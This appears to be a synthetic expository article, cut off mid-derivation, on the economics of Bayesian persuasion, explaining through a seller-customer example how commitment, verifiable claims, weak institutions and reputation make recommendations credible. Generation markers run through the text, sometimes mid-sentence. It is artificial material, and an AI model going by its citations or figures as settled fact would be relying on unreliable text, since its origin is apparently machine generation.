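# Why receivers follow recommendations: commitment, reputation and credibility in repeated persuasion

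## Background: what makes a recommendation worth following

In economics, the theory of persuasion studies how one party can change what another does by controlling what the other learns. The sender knows a fact relevant to the receiver's decision, has a stake in that decision, and sends the receiver a message about the fact. Examples of sender and receiver are a prosecutor and a judge, a brokerage and its clients, and a video platform and its viewers. Most of the theory assumes a rational receiver, who knows that the sender has an interest in her choice and allows for it. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) takes the central puzzle of the subject to be why such a receiver should listen at all.

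### A seller and a customer

A small example from Best and Quigley (2017), *Persuasion for the Long Run*, shows the puzzle and the main answers to it. A seller offers a good at a fixed price of 2. One good in three is of high quality and worth 3 to the customer; the rest are of low quality and worth 1. The customer therefore gains 1 by buying a high-quality good and loses 1 by buying a low-quality one. The seller earns 1 from any sale, and both get 0 if the customer doesn't buy. Only the seller sees the quality. The seller sends the customer a message, and she then decides whether to buy.

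The quality of the good is the state. Before any message, both parties assign probability 1/3 to high quality and 2/3 to low, and these probabilities are the prior. Under the prior, the good is worth 5/3 to the customer on average, which is less than the price, so she does not buy. A customer who believes with probability μ that the good is of high quality expects to gain 2μ − 1 by buying, so she buys if μ is at least 1/2. The seller therefore wants to raise her belief from 1/3 to at least 1/2 for as many goods as possible.

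How far a message moves her belief depends on when the seller sends it. A signalling scheme is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each message. Given the scheme, Bayes' rule fixes what the customer should believe after the message "buy" (her posterior belief):

P(high | "buy") = [1/3 × P("buy" | high)] ÷ [1/3 × P("buy" | high) + 2/3 × P("buy" | low)]

A "buy" recommendation raises the buyer's belief that a good is high-quality from 1/3 to 1 if the seller recommends only high-quality goods, but leaves it at 1/3 if the seller recommends every good.

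Bayes' rule also requires that the customer's posterior beliefs, averaged over all the messages the seller might send, equal her prior. If "buy" raises her belief, some other message has to lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that rationality imposes no other restriction, so some scheme can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to her prior.

### Why unsupported talk earns nothing

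Suppose the seller can say anything without being held to it. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes such messages, known as cheap talk, as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. If customers believed a seller who said "buy", a seller with a low-quality good would say it too, because a sale earns the seller 1 and telling the truth earns 0. Customers foresee this and ignore the recommendation.

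Vaguer language does not help the seller. In an equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing their behaviour alone. Every message the seller uses must therefore bring the same chance of a sale, since otherwise the seller would drop the less profitable ones. But the customer's beliefs average 1/3 across messages, so at least one message leaves her belief at 1/3 or below, and she does not buy after that message. The chance of a sale must then be zero after every message, and both parties get 0. Little proves more generally that a sender cannot persuade a rational receiver if the sender cares only about getting a higher action from the receiver and faces no other constraint.

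In a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium. If the receiver ignores the messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the receiver is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when the two sides want the same thing. A worker who would enjoy a demanding job only if she is able can tell the employer how able she is, and the employer can believe her. They reach a different conclusion about a worker who wants the demanding job whatever her ability. Her talk, like the seller's, conveys nothing because she would make the same claim either way.

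The failure comes from having one good and a yes-or-no decision. With more than one good, a sender who wants the same outcome whatever the facts can sometimes be credible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller does not care which one sells, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

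Little groups the solutions to the puzzle into five kinds: messages that are easier to send when the news is good, interests that partly coincide, claims that the receiver can verify, a sender's concern for reputation, and commitment to a rule. Only reputation and commitment are available in the example, because the seller can recommend a bad product as easily as a good one and wants the sale either way, and the customer cannot inspect the product before paying.

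### What commitment adds

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the basis of what economists now call Bayesian persuasion, assumes that the sender can commit. The sender chooses a signalling scheme before anyone knows the state. This scheme binds the sender, who cannot distort or withhold the resulting message. The receiver sees both the scheme and the message, then acts. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, distinguish this from cheap talk by its timing, since in cheap talk the informed party picks a message only after learning the state.

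A seller with this power could commit to honesty, saying "buy" for every high-quality good and "don't buy" for every low-quality one. Customers would follow the advice. The seller would sell one good in three and earn 1/3 on average, and the customer's average surplus would also be 1/3.

The seller can do better by also recommending some low-quality goods. Let q be the share of low-quality goods that get a "buy". After a "buy", the customer believes the good is high-quality with probability 1/(1 + 2q), which is at least 1/2 when q is at most 1/2. Within that range, the seller earns (1 + 2q)/3 per good and the customer gains (1 − 2q)/3.

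| What the seller does | Low-quality goods that get a "buy" | Belief after "buy" | Seller earns | Customer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbles, saying "buy" every time | all | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Commits to honesty | none | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Commits to a little exaggeration | one in four | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Commits to the seller's best scheme | one in two | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |

No scheme earns more than 2/3. A customer buys only at a belief of 1/2 or more, and beliefs average 1/3, so the share of customers who buy, multiplied by 1/2, cannot exceed 1/3, which means that at most 2/3 of customers buy. The 2/3 is the commitment payoff, the most that a sender able to commit could earn on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other arrangement for communication between the same two parties, whatever the degree of commitment, gives the sender a larger gain.

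A high-quality sale is worth 1 to each side, while a low-quality sale only transfers 1 from the customer to the seller. The two payoffs therefore add up to 2/3 in every row of the table except babbling. All of that value comes from getting customers to listen. Moving from honesty to the seller's best scheme adds nothing to the total and transfers the customer's half to the seller.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts only if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case and can design the investigation, but must report its result. The prosecutor's best design returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three of every seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent. Her decisions are still rational, because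 a "guilty" result raises her probability of guilt to exactly 0.5.

Two features of the seller's best scheme carry over to this case and, with some qualifications, to optimal schemes in general. First, the receiver is certain that the action the sender likes least is right whenever she takes it. The seller never says "don't buy" about a high-quality good, because that would lose a sale. Second, the receiver is only just willing to take the action the sender wants. If she were more confident than she needed to be, the seller could recommend more low-quality goods and she would still buy.

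### The persuasiveness condition

The same reasoning extends to any finite number of states and actions. Write μ(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, σ(a | ω) for the probability that the sender recommends action a in that state, and u(ω, a) for the receiver's payoff. A scheme is persuasive (many authors say obedient) if, for every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

Σ μ(ω) × σ(a | ω) × [u(ω, a) − u(ω, a′)] ≥ 0,

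where the sum runs over all states ω. Zu, Iyer and Xu (2024), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, derive it directly from Bayes' rule. On hearing "do a", the receiver works out her posterior belief in each state and compares her expected payoff from a with her expected payoff from a′. Every posterior has the same denominator, the total probability of hearing "do a", so multiplying through by it leaves the expression above. A recommendation that the sender never makes satisfies the condition trivially.

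For the seller, the condition on "buy" reads

1/3 × P("buy" | high) × 1 + 2/3 × P("buy" | low) × (−1) ≥ 0,

so the seller may recommend low-quality goods at most half as often as high-quality ones. The matching condition on "don't buy" then holds automatically, because a customer who would walk away without advice needs little encouragement to do so.

Both the condition and the sender's average payoff are linear in the probabilities σ(a | ω), so finding the best persuasive scheme is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The seller maximises 1/3 × P("buy" | high) + 2/3 × P("buy" | low) within the limit just given, and does so by recommending "buy" with probability 1 when quality is high and 1/2 when it is low. A persuasive scheme always exists, because recommending the receiver's best action in every state satisfies the condition for any prior.

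The inequality also applies to cases very different from a sale. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, apply it to a regulator who wants to stop a depositor from running on a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Running pays the depositor 0. Staying pays y, a number between 0 and 1, if the bank is solvent and −1 if it is insolvent. Under the best obedient rule for the regulator, the regulator never recommends running from a solvent bank and recommends running from an insolvent one with probability 1 − y, so the regulator recommends running less often when the depositor has more to gain by staying.

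### Why recommendations are enough

Real senders publish ratings, write descriptions and show photographs as well as recommending actions. Theorists can treat all of these messages as recommendations because of a result called the revelation principle. As Bergemann and Morris explain, every message leads to some action in equilibrium, so the analyst may as well label the message with that action.

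Suppose the seller uses three labels. "Superb" goes to half of the high-quality products, "good" to the other half and to a quarter of the low-quality products, and "ordinary" to the rest. The customer's belief that a product is high-quality is 1 after "superb", 1/2 after "good" and 0 after "ordinary", so she buys after "superb" and after "good". If the seller replaces both of those labels with "buy", her belief after "buy" is 2/3, a weighted average of the two beliefs it replaces. She still buys, and the seller still sells half of the products. Merging messages that lead to the same action never gives the receiver a reason to choose differently, because an action that is best at each of several beliefs is also best at their average.

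Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever a sender can achieve with some scheme, the sender can also achieve with one that only recommends actions and that the receiver always follows. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) uses this result to compare Bayesian persuasion with a model in which the commitments concern payments instead of disclosure. Bergemann and Morris list four conditions for the result: the sender can choose any scheme, the receiver bears no cost in using information, there is only one sender, and the setting is static. The static condition needs care when persuasion is repeated, because information released over time can also reward or punish behaviour.

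### What receivers have to know

For the persuasiveness condition to guarantee that a receiver will follow a recommendation, she must know her own payoffs (here, what each quality is worth to her), the prior and the scheme. She must also reason by Bayes' rule and act on the result, so that she follows persuasive recommendations and no others. The sender must know the receiver's payoffs to judge how much exaggeration she will tolerate.

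A small error in the customer's beliefs can wipe out the seller's earnings. Suppose the seller recommends half of the low-quality goods, but the customer believes that 30 percent of goods are of high quality instead of a third. Her belief after "buy" is then about 0.46, so she walks away, and the seller's earnings fall from 2/3 to 0. The same happens if she has the prior right but thinks that the seller recommends 60 percent of low-quality goods. If the seller recommended only high-quality goods and the customer knew this, she would follow the advice however rare she thought such goods were. But she would walk away even from an honest seller if she wrongly suspected that 60 percent of low-quality goods get a "buy". Even when she makes no mistake, the 2/3 scheme leaves her indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the sender prefers. This assumption matters less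 than the assumptions that she knows the prior and the scheme, because a seller who recommends 49 percent of low-quality goods gives her a strict reason to buy and still earns 0.66.

In *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, Zhang and Li (2026) call the standard model a transparent benchmark and contrast it with recommendation systems in use. A platform may apply a binding policy in some instances and keep its discretion in others, while the user sees neither the policy nor which case she is in. How much receivers know is disputed. If they do not know the prior, the condition needs another justification. Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021) suggested the platform's interest in its own reputation in the first version of *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*.

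### The temptation to cheat

Knowledge of the scheme is the hardest of these requirements to meet, because the seller has a reason to depart from the scheme. Under the 2/3 scheme, a seller who sees a low-quality good tosses a coin and says "buy" on heads and "don't buy" on tails. On tails, the seller earns 0 by following the scheme and 1 by saying "buy" anyway. As long as customers keep believing the recommendations, a seller who always cheats on tails sells every good and earns 1 on average instead of 2/3, while each customer loses 1/3 on average. Customers who expect this don't believe the recommendations, and the outcome is babbling again. The seller would therefore like to be bound to the scheme before seeing the good, despite wanting to depart from it later.

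A seller who has promised honesty faces the same temptation to cheat, since each low-quality good truthfully described is a lost sale. But if that seller recommends a low-quality good, the customer who buys it knows the seller lied. Under the 2/3 scheme, half of all recommended goods are of low quality by design, so one disappointed customer cannot tell whether the seller followed the coin toss. Cheating only raises the share of recommended goods that are of low quality, from half if the seller keeps to the scheme to two thirds if the seller always cheats.

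Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the seller keeps the promise, and they name settings where they think this assumption is reasonable, such as those where the law requires disclosure. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) is one of a growing number of papers that relax the assumption. A seller who trades only once has no reason to keep a promise that nothing enforces, but a seller who expects to trade again may have one.

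### Many customers, one seller

Best and Quigley set the example in a market that runs for many periods. One seller stays throughout and cares about earnings in every period, weighting a payoff t periods ahead by δ^t, where δ is below 1 and measures patience. Each period brings a new good, which is high quality with probability 1/3 regardless of what came before, and a new customer, who decides whether to buy it and never returns. She is a short-run receiver, meaning she cares only about her own purchase. Zu and colleagues use a similar arrangement to study a long-lived online platform that recommends videos or job candidates to a stream of users.

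If the seller could commit and everyone knew the prior, repetition would change nothing, and the seller would use the 2/3 scheme in each period. Without commitment or any record of the past, every period is the same cheap-talk game, and the seller earns 0 in each. Repetition can matter between these two cases, when customers know something about what the seller told earlier customers and how the goods turned out, perhaps from reviews, which may be wrong. Best and Quigley point out that a seller caught lying today is then ignored tomorrow.

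Short-run customers buy only once, so they have no reason to punish a seller for past lies. A customer who expected to return might refuse a good bargain today to teach the seller a lesson, but a short-run customer will buy even from a known liar if she thinks this particular recommendation is more likely right than wrong. A poor record therefore reduces the seller's sales only to the extent that it makes later customers doubt the next recommendation.

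## The view that commitment can be assumed

The seller is tempted to cheat because they see a good's quality before choosing what to say about it. Many senders never get that choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption by pointing to settings where, before anyone knows the facts, a law, a procedure or the design of a test has fixed what the sender will report.

### Where something already binds the sender

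Their prosecutor works under such a law. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the United States Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor who fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. A prosecutor who wants convictions will report incriminating evidence anyway, so every result reaches the judge. The prosecutor still chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the 60 percent conviction rate depends on those choices. If an unexpected witness comes forward, the ruling obliges the prosecutor to report testimony that he or she would not have sought.

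Other senders follow a fixed procedure. A school cannot avoid learning how well its students did, but it can adopt a coarse grading scale, and a rating agency can fix the method by which it scores hospitals. Academic departments have rules about the information they collect for tenure reviews. According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, such rules are binding because of contracts or, less formally, reputation. In medicine, the major journals consider a randomised trial only if the investigators registered it before enrolling anyone, and departing from the registered design invalidates the study. Sometimes the receiver watches the whole process, as when a soft-drink maker holds a public taste test.

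The case for assuming commitment is strongest when the sender designs a test without knowing how it will turn out. Suppose the seller cannot judge quality and sends each good to a laboratory. Every high-quality good passes the test, and so do half of the low-quality goods, because the instrument is too crude to detect their defects. The customer knows how the test works and sees the result. The seller earns 2/3 per good, as under the coin toss, but cannot cheat as it could on tails, because the instrument supplies the randomness and the seller learns nothing that the customer does not.

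Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender using an optimal scheme never wants to generate further information, so the seller has no reason to order a second test after seeing the first result. In the example, a good that passed will sell anyway, and a good that failed is certainly of low quality. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that letting the seller hide a bad result changes nothing if the customer knows which test the seller ran and the seller cannot forge a result, because the customer can treat silence as a fail.

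The commitment payoff is a useful upper bound even when nothing binds the sender. An institution that made the seller's recommendations credible would be worth at most 2/3 per good to the seller. The bound does not determine how much of that amount a seller can get without commitment.

### When commitment makes a difference

Some senders lose nothing by being unable to commit. If the sender and the receiver want exactly the same thing, full information is best for both, and cheap talk can convey it. If their interests are directly opposed, the sender does best by revealing nothing, which babbling achieves without commitment.

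For the cases in between, Kamenica and Lin's *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2025, first circulated in 2024) gives a simple criterion. The sender gains from commitment exactly when the sender's best scheme has to randomise, meaning that in at least one state it sends more than one message with positive probability. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and it holds generically, meaning that the payoffs for which it fails form a set of measure zero. It compares the commitment payoff with the sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium, so a sender who doesn't need commitment by this criterion may still end up babbling.

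An optimal deterministic scheme needs no commitment in the generic case, where the receiver strictly prefers the recommended action after each message. If the sender preferred another of the recommended actions in some state, the sender could send the message for that action with a small probability in that state. The receiver would still follow both messages and the sender would earn more, so the original scheme would not be optimal. The sender therefore already likes the prescribed message best in every state and would send it without being bound to.

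For the other direction, suppose that a cheap-talk equilibrium earns the commitment payoff. Generically, the sender is never indifferent between two actions in a given state, so the sender will not mix between messages that lead to different actions. All the messages sent in a given state must then lead to the same action, and a deterministic scheme that merges them does equally well. (The full proof also has to rule out randomising by the receiver.)

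The prosecutor example illustrates the theorem. The prosecutor's best investigation randomises, reporting 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty and clearing the rest. It leads to convictions in 60 percent of cases, whereas cheap talk would lead to none. Commitment would still help a prosecutor who could not randomise, because the best deterministic investigation reports the truth and leads to convictions in 30 percent of cases.

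Kamenica and Lin also ask how often commitment has no value. If the sender's and the receiver's payoffs are drawn independently at random and there are n possible actions, the probability that commitment has no value is at least 1/nⁿ, and it approaches this bound as the number of states grows. With many states, it is about 1/4 for two actions and 1/27 for three. These figures are a poor guide to sellers, whose payoffs are nothing like random draws. Kamenica and Lin cite Best and Quigley's result that, for almost every prior, a sender who cares only about the receiver's action either gets the ideal outcome without giving any information or needs to randomise. A seller whose customers would not buy unprompted needs to randomise.

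Kamenica and Lin use the theorem to show that if a school benefits from committing to a grading policy, it prefers an unfair one, meaning one that gives different grades to some students who are alike in every respect that matters to the school or to employers. If a fair policy is best for the school, the school loses nothing by letting teachers grade at their discretion.

### The trouble with checking a random rule

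In *Bayesian persuasion and information design*, an editorial on the field's open problems, Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021) raise the main objection to assuming commitment. Randomised messages are hard to verify and enforce, because an inspector may be unable to tell a truly random message from one the sender picked from among the permitted messages. Like the disappointed customer, the inspector then cannot tell whether the seller followed the coin toss. Honesty would be easier to police, but it earns the seller only 1/3.

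Kamenica and Lin's theorem makes the objection more serious. Generically, a sender who needs commitment to reach the best payoff also needs to randomise, so the assumption matters in just those cases where outsiders have the most difficulty checking it. Laws and contracts do not answer the objection, because a court cannot punish a breach it cannot detect.

The crude laboratory test does answer it, because nobody chooses the message, but a sender has to find a test with the right flaws. Kamenica and colleagues note that a prosecutor may have several forensic tests available and be unable to design a new one. The seller is in a similar position. An instrument that misses the defects in 40 percent of low-quality goods earns the seller 0.6, but one that misses them in 60 percent earns nothing, because a pass no longer persuades anyone.

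### Claims that the receiver can verify

A sender without commitment may still be able to prove things. In Titova and Zhang (2025), *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, the sender sees the state and makes a statement about it that must be true but can be incomplete. The sender always wants a higher action from the receiver. Such a sender can earn the commitment payoff if and only if some optimal outcome is deterministic and gives the sender, in every state, at least as much as proving that state outright would. An outcome is deterministic if the receiver's action in each state is certain.

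The running example does not meet the condition on determinism. A seller with a high-quality good can prove its quality and make the sale, so the customer infers from a lack of proof that the good is low-quality. The seller therefore earns 1/3, the same as from committing to honesty. The prosecutor's best scheme also treats some innocent defendants differently from others, so it cannot be achieved this way either.

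More detail about the goods can rescue the seller. Suppose that all high-quality goods and half of the low-quality ones come from a new factory, that the rest come from an old one, and that the seller can prove where a good was made. The seller shows a certificate of origin for every good from the new factory and says nothing more about it. A customer who sees the certificate believes with probability 1/2 that the good is of high quality, so she buys. The seller sells two goods in three, without tossing a coin or making a promise. (Because the customer is exactly indifferent, this is one of the rare exceptions to Kamenica and Lin's theorem: the best scheme is deterministic, yet cheap talk would earn nothing.)

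Titova and Zhang prove that this works quite generally when the receiver has two actions and the state varies continuously. With a finite number of states, the sender falls short of the commitment payoff by less than the probability of one borderline state, so the loss is negligible if each state is improbable. With three or more actions, a deterministic optimum still exists if the state is continuous, but the sender may prefer to prove the truth in some states, and then cannot get the commitment payoff.

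These results weaken the objection about random rules, since a sender can use fine differences between goods in place of a coin toss. But they require the receiver to be able to check each statement. If a customer cannot tell a genuine certificate from a forged one, the certificate is just cheap talk.

### Tests that the sender can repeat and conceal

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* keeps the assumption that the sender cannot fabricate results, but drops the assumptions that the receiver sees which experiments the sender runs and that the sender reports all of them. The sender starts without knowing the state, runs experiments in private and shows the receiver any selection of the results. The receiver does not know how many experiments the sender could run.

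In the paper, such a sender can still be credible if the test is made stricter, so that selective reporting brings the overall error rate to the right level. Suppose a seller is equally likely to be able to run one test or two on each good, and shows the customer a pass if there is one. Every high-quality good passes the test, as do 38.2 percent of low-quality goods. A low-quality good then gets at least one pass with probability 0.382 if the seller has one test and 0.618 if the seller has two, which averages to 1/2. A customer who sees a pass allows for the selection, assigns probability 1/2 to the good being high quality, and buys, so the seller earns 2/3.

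The construction needs results that nobody can forge, a sender with at least one experiment, and a receiver with a "punishing" action. A punishing action is best for the receiver under some belief, and in every state the sender likes it no better than any action the optimal scheme recommends. Declining to buy is such an action here. Without one, the result can fail, because a sender with a spare experiment can use it to learn the state privately and then stay silent whenever silence is in the sender's interest.

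Our seller must have at least one experiment for every good to earn exactly 2/3. A sender who cares only about the receiver's action can earn the optimal scheme's payoff only if the probability of having no experiment is no higher than the lowest probability, across states, with which the scheme recommends the sender's least favoured action. For our seller that lowest probability is zero, because the scheme never recommends "don't buy" for a high-quality good. But the loss is small if the seller rarely lacks an experiment. A seller with none for one good in a hundred fails to sell that good and can still earn 0.66 on average.

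*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who first runs a public experiment and may then run more in secret. Their example is drug companies, which register trials before a drug is approved and can run unregistered trials afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument that an optimal sender wants no further information does not settle this case, because a sender who can hide bad results has more to gain from running more experiments.

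Suppose a buyer can order zero, two or three units, and the seller earns 1 on each. She orders nothing if she thinks the probability of high quality is below 1/3, two units if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three if it is higher. If her prior is below 1/3, the seller's best public test leaves her belief at either 0 or 1/3. When it is 1/3, the seller could secretly run a decisive test and publish the result only if it is good, and a good result would raise her order from two units to three. A buyer who suspects this becomes more pessimistic when she sees no further result, and orders nothing.

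Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender could not do better by revealing any of the states that the belief allows for. When payoffs are monotone, as in this example, a sender whose optimal scheme induces only credible beliefs can earn the commitment payoff whatever the receiver thinks about the number of hidden tests. If the scheme induces a belief that is not credible, then for some kinds of uncertainty about that number the sender earns less than the commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The prosecutor's scheme and the seller's scheme in the running example induce only credible beliefs, because the receiver has just two actions and, once persuaded, takes the one the sender wants. The sender's loss depends on the receiver being uncertain about the number of tests. If the buyer knows that the seller has exactly five tests left, the seller can run five uninformative ones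 and publish them all to prove that nothing is missing.

The two papers seem to contradict each other on the three-unit order, for which the main theorem of *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* gives the full commitment payoff. They differ over what a receiver may believe when she sees unexpected evidence. The main theorem allows a buyer who receives unexpected proof of high quality to conclude that the good is of low quality, and fear of this reaction deters the seller from deviating. Dai and colleagues rule out beliefs that contradict the evidence, which is surely the more sensible assumption for a buyer who holds proof. A November 2026 revision of *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* considers the same restriction and extends its result under a further condition. For senders who care only about the action, that condition is equivalent to credibility, so little of the disagreement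 remains.

Drug trials also show that sponsors often fail to meet a legal duty to report results. Dai and colleagues cite a study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of 4,209 trials whose results were due to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9 percent met the one-year deadline. Falsifying data is less common and usually carries harsher penalties, so "hidden but not forged" fairly describes the problem in this industry. The low rate of compliance is also a reason not to treat a reporting law as commitment without asking who enforces it.

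### Rules that bind only some of the time

An institution may hold the sender to a rule on most occasions and fail on others. Suppose the seller announces a rule that recommends every high-quality good and a share q of low-quality ones. For each good, the rule binds with probability r. Otherwise the seller is free and says "buy" whatever the quality. The customer knows q and r but cannot tell whether a particular recommendation came from the rule. She therefore faces

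P("buy" | high) = 1 and P("buy" | low) = r × q + (1 − r).

The customer follows the recommendation only if the second probability is at most 1/2. The seller can lower that probability by announcing a stricter rule. The strictest rule is honesty (q = 0), which reduces the condition to 1 − r ≤ 1/2, so "buy" can be worth following only if r is at least 1/2. The customer needs to hear "don't buy" about at least half of the low-quality goods, and only a seller bound by the rule ever says it.

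When r is above 1/2, the seller can exaggerate in the announced rule as well, and the best choice is q = 1 − 1/(2r).

| Probability that the rule binds | Low-quality goods the rule recommends | Low-quality goods that get a "buy" in all | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | none | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.49 | none | 0.51 | 0 |

The seller loses nothing as the probability that the announced rule binds falls from 1 to 1/2, provided the rule becomes stricter to compensate. Just below 1/2, the seller loses everything. This threshold depends on the prior probability p that a good is of high quality. For p below 1/2, the threshold is (1 − 2p)/(1 − p), which is 8/9 when one good in ten is of high quality.

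*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) analyses the general version of this model. In its main example, a country's leader commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest 2, 1 or 0 in an economy that is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the probability that the economy is good is at least 3/4, 0 if it thinks the probability is below 1/4, and 1 otherwise. If the bank is fully independent, the leader orders a vague report that leaves the firm's belief at either 3/4 or 1/4, so investment averages 3/2.

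If the leader can replace the report one time in three, the vague report no longer gets the firm to invest 2. The leader then does best to order a report that fully reveals the state of the economy. Good news still raises the firm's belief to 3/4, and average investment is 4/3. If the leader can replace the report more often than that, even a fully revealing report cannot persuade the firm to invest 2, and investment drops to 1.

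The firm is better off with the weaker bank. Its expected profit is 1/4 when the bank is fully independent and 1/3 when the bank is independent two times in three, because the leader has to supply more information to be believed. Customers in the running example don't benefit in this way, since the seller always adjusts the rule to leave them indifferent.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that sudden drops like these occur, at some prior and some level of credibility, whenever the sender can benefit from persuasion, but that a drop starting from full credibility is possible only in knife-edge cases. The second result supports assuming commitment, because it means an institution that almost always binds is nearly always worth almost as much as a perfect one. They also report that in Min (2021), where the sender's preferences can depend on the state, a higher probability of commitment never hurts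 the sender, and in a standard cheap-talk example some chance of commitment is strictly better for both sides than none.

All of this assumes that the receiver knows how often the rule binds and what it prescribes. In Zhang and Li's model, she still knows how often the rule binds, but not what it prescribes or what the sender wants. Instead, a trusted certifier publishes a sample of past recommendations, each with the true state. The receiver starts with a finite list of ways the system might work, uses the records to update her beliefs about them, and checks whether following each recommendation would be best for her on average. The channel opens only if every recommendation passes this check.

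The customer in the running example would not have to work out separately what the rule prescribes and what the seller does when free. Suppose the rule binds three times in four. Half of all low-quality goods get a "buy" if the rule recommends a third of them and a free seller always says "buy", or if the rule recommends two thirds of them and a free seller is honest. The records look the same in both cases, and the advice is equally good. Zhang and Li show that enough records will open the channel with high probability if the receiver is strictly better off following the advice. That excludes the scheme that earns the seller 2/3, because it leaves the customer indifferent. A seller who recommends only 40 percent of low-quality goods and earns 0.6 would qualify. In a version of the check that does not use the list of possible systems, halving the receiver's margin roughly quadruples the number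 of records she needs.

The guarantee depends on where the records come from. Zhang and Li assume that the sender cannot influence the sample, earns nothing from it, and works under the same system afterwards. If a seller could influence the sample and planned to cheat later, they would have a reason to recommend only good products while the certifier was collecting records.

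## The view that reputation takes the place of commitment

Laws, laboratory tests and certifiers restrict what the seller can do. A seller with only a reputation at stake is still free to cheat, but later customers see the record and may stop believing the recommendations. If losing their trust would reduce future profits enough, a seller who expects many more customers can be credible without any outside institution.

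### How a sender earns credibility

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who does not know whether the sender is a friend who always tells the truth or an opponent whose interests conflict sharply with the receiver's. The receiver can tell them apart only by their behaviour, so an opponent may give accurate and valuable information for a while to pass for a friend, and later exploit that reputation by lying. The theory explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts and when they break down.

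A perfectly informed friend never says anything false, so one lie exposes the opponent. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to senders with imperfect information, such as a financial journalist who can trade on the effects of a misleading report. Even an honest journalist is sometimes wrong, so the public cannot be sure that a false report was a lie. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that he is dishonest. The coin toss in the 2/3 scheme gives the seller similar cover. But the journalist gains by misleading the market whatever the news, while the seller is happy for customers to know the truth about high-quality goods.

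Both models below build on an idea that Kreps and Wilson (1982) used in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* to explain why players seek reputations. Economists had long observed informally that players try to appear tough or benevolent early in a game, but some formal analyses of finite games predicted no such behaviour. Kreps and Wilson added a small doubt about the players' payoffs, which gives a player a reason to imitate a different kind of player. In both models, customers think the seller may be a commitment type, who always follows one fixed scheme, or a strategic seller, who cares about earnings and may imitate the commitment type. The seller's reputation is the probability customers assign to the seller being the commitment type after seeing the record.

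Rayo and Segal (2010) suggested in *Optimal Information Disclosure* that a long-lived platform could earn its credibility through reputation. The main support for this suggestion comes from two theorems by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine.

### Why customers cannot doubt an imitator for long

Suppose each customer sees what the seller said about every earlier good and how good it was. (Whether receivers can see this much is a separate dispute.) Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied imitation of a type that never randomises, such as an honest seller. Suppose customers initially believe the seller is the honest type with probability 1/100, and that a strategic seller would also recommend every high-quality good.

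Customers refuse a "buy" only if they expect at least half of low-quality goods to get one. If the seller has a low-quality good in such a period and says "don't buy", the probability that customers assign to the honest type at least doubles by Bayes' rule, because an honest seller was certain to send this message and customers had given it a probability of at most 1/2. Six doublings take the probability of the honest type from 1/100 to 0.64. Once it is above 1/2, customers must expect fewer than half of low-quality goods to get a "buy", so they follow the advice. A seller who imitates the honest type therefore loses sales only until customers have seen six honest descriptions of low-quality goods, which takes about nine goods on average. After that every high-quality good sells, so a patient seller is sure of earning almost 1/3.

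To earn more, the seller has to imitate a type who randomises. Customers see that type's messages but not the randomisation behind them. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the argument to such cases. One such commitment type recommends every high-quality good and 40 percent of low-quality ones. Customers who knew they faced this type would follow the advice, and the seller would earn 0.6.

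A strategic seller can imitate this type by tossing a biased coin. Customers forecast the seller's record by averaging over the types they consider possible, with a weight of 1/100 on the commitment type. They therefore give any record at least 1/100 of the probability it would have if the seller were the commitment type. Over the seller's whole career, the logarithm of the probability they give the record is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, below the logarithm of its probability under the commitment type.

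Each period in which customers refuse a "buy" uses up part of that allowance. To refuse, they must expect at least half of low-quality goods to get a "buy", when the true share is 40 percent. The average cost of this mistake in one period is at least

2/3 × [0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5)] ≈ 0.0134.

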